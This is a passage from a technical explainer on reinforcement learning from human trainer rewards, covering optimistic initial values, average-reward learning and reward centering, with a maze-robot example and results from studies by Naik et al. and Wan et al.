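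The program could instead explore only in its imagined walks, while the robot keeps taking the move that looks best. Knox and Stone saw a problem with this too, because the reward model changes with every key press. If the program resets its values to high numbers at each step, it loses everything it worked out under earlier, similar models. If it sets them high only at the beginning, they no longer encourage exploration by the time the trainer's feedback arrives.

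Their longer article is less firm, saying that "some form of mild optimism" might be enough, or simply a realistic start, in which the reward model begins at an estimate of the average reward. Knox and Stone left both ideas to future work.

Giving unvisited cells a realistic starting value would directly address the loop in the example. If the robot has been earning 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, an unvisited cell would start at 50 instead of 0, so it would look neither better nor worse than the familiar cells. But a small error in the estimated average reward causes a large error in the starting value. An estimate that is off by 0.1 per step shifts the starting value by 10.

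### Measuring reward against its average

The designer can avoid that difficulty by measuring every reward against the average, so that 0 means "as good as usual". Average-reward learning does this for continuing tasks. It drops the discount factor and ranks policies by their long-run reward per step. A state's value is then the sum of all later differences between the reward and the average, which measures how much better or worse it is to start there than in a typical state.

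Reward centering brings the same idea to agents that keep a discount factor. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a result that goes back to work by David Blackwell in 1962. In a continuing task, the discounted value of a state splits into

average reward/(1 − γ) + (how much better than average the state is) + (an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1).

The first part is the same for every state, so it can't help the agent choose between actions, and at high γ it is by far the largest. Naik and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring, where the step from A to B earns 3 and the other two steps earn nothing, for an average of 1 per step.

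| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Ordinary value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

The states' values differ by about 1 or 2 at either γ. With ordinary values, the agent has to learn a number near 100 separately for each state before those differences become visible, whereas centered values let it learn the common part once, as a single number.

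The agent doesn't know the average in advance, so it estimates it while learning. After each step it computes an error,

error = reward − estimated average + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value of the action taken).

It then moves the action's value slightly in the direction of the error, and moves the estimated average in the same direction by a different amount. If steps keep turning out better than expected, both numbers rise.

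Centering removes most of the advantage of the familiar cells on the robot's loop. The average is 0.5, so each step on the loop now earns 0, and the loop is worth 0. A step into the unjudged neighboring cell earns −0.5 and leads to a value of 0. Staying is now better by 0.5 instead of 50, which is close to the result full sweeps would give.

The robot then leaves the loop after fewer punishments. Suppose the loop has two steps and the trainer punishes one of them on each lap. Without centering, and with the neighboring cell stuck at 0, the robot leaves only when the loop's total is negative, which takes five punishments. With centering, it leaves after two or three, depending on how quickly the other numbers adjust.

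Centering keeps the robot from assigning very low values to the unvisited parts of the maze, but it doesn't show where the water is. The robot still has to reach those parts before the trainer can praise anything it does there.

Centering also requires a continuing task. Naik and colleagues point out that in an episodic maze with a reward of −1 for every step, subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, so all policies become equally good. If a trainer gives mostly positive rewards in an episodic task, centering would amount to a penalty on every step, and the agent could learn to end the episode early by falling into a pit.

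### Tests of centering with programmed rewards

Naik and colleagues first tested centering with Q-learning on a queuing problem. The agent decides whether to accept incoming jobs, which give rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8, while the number of free servers changes. The agent did worse when γ was close to 1 without centering, but not with it, and for many settings the centered agent kept improving as γ rose to 1. At γ = 0.999, the typical size of the learned values was 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it.

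They then added a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward. Ordinary Q-learning learned quite differently in each of the five variants, although they all had the same best policy. With centering, the agent learned in much the same way every time. This is the more important result for an agent with a human trainer, because the constant-shift argument for continuing tasks holds for agents that have finished learning, and a generally generous trainer can still slow down one that has not.

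A larger study, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025), found that centering helps with high γ but doesn't remove the problem. It tested five common algorithms that use neural networks on 21 continuing tasks, mostly simulated robots and Atari games. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 made most agents on the robot tasks worse, and adding 100 to every reward ruined almost all of them.

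Centering completely removed the harm from the added constant. It only reduced the harm from the higher γ, and many agents still did notably worse at 0.999, so Wan and colleagues advise designers to keep tuning γ. For an algorithm called SAC, centering improved performance by an average of 158% over 15 robot tasks, but most of that average came from one task, a swimming robot, which improved by 2,273%. The average over the other 14 tasks is about 7%.

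These failures resemble the one Knox and Stone suspected, but they probably have a different main cause. If agents failed only because unvisited states looked bad, subtracting 100 from every reward should have had a different effect from adding 100, because subtracting makes unvisited states look unusually good. Wan and colleagues report similar results in both cases. That fits the explanation that a neural network has trouble representing small differences on top of a very large common value. So their tests show that centering makes it easier to learn with a high γ, but they don't directly test whether it gets an agent out of a familiar corner.

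Wan and colleagues also found that agents could get stuck, which is closer to the robot's problem. This happened to several agents in five tasks that never returned the agent to a starting position. In one run, a simulated humanoid that was supposed to stand up spent a long time in a small set of low positions, although it could have left them. When the researchers added rare random resets, at most one in every 100 steps on average, the agents generally learned much better policies. The resets helped partly by freeing stuck agents and partly by keeping agents in a smaller set of states.

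A trainer could do something similar in the maze by occasionally placing the robot in a random cell. The program would then update values there, and the trainer could praise steps near the water without waiting for the robot to find it. Sending the robot back to the start, as the resets in Wan and colleagues' tasks did, would help less because the neglected cells are at the other end of the maze.

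### What live trainers would add

Knox and Stone did not use human trainers to test any of these changes to the starting values or the average. Naik and colleagues and Wan and colleagues used only rewards that programmers had written, so their results provide no direct evidence about an agent whose reward depends on a person's mood, attention and reaction to what the agent just did.

With a human trainer, the average would keep changing. Suppose praise has averaged 0.5 per step and the trainer stops pressing keys because the robot has learned the route. Each silent step at first counts as −0.5 to a centered agent, like a mild punishment, and becomes neutral only as the agent's estimate of the average falls to zero. If the estimate falls slowly, the robot may leave a route that its trainer was happy with.

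The maze session is also much shorter than Naik and colleagues' experiments with Q-learning, ending after 450 steps when the shortest of those ran for 20,000. A program with a map can make up some of the difference by planning. At aVI-TAMER's median of 589 updates per step, it would make about 265,000 updates in a full session, which might be enough to learn an average. But the trainer's feedback would still come from only 450 steps and cover only places the robot had visited.
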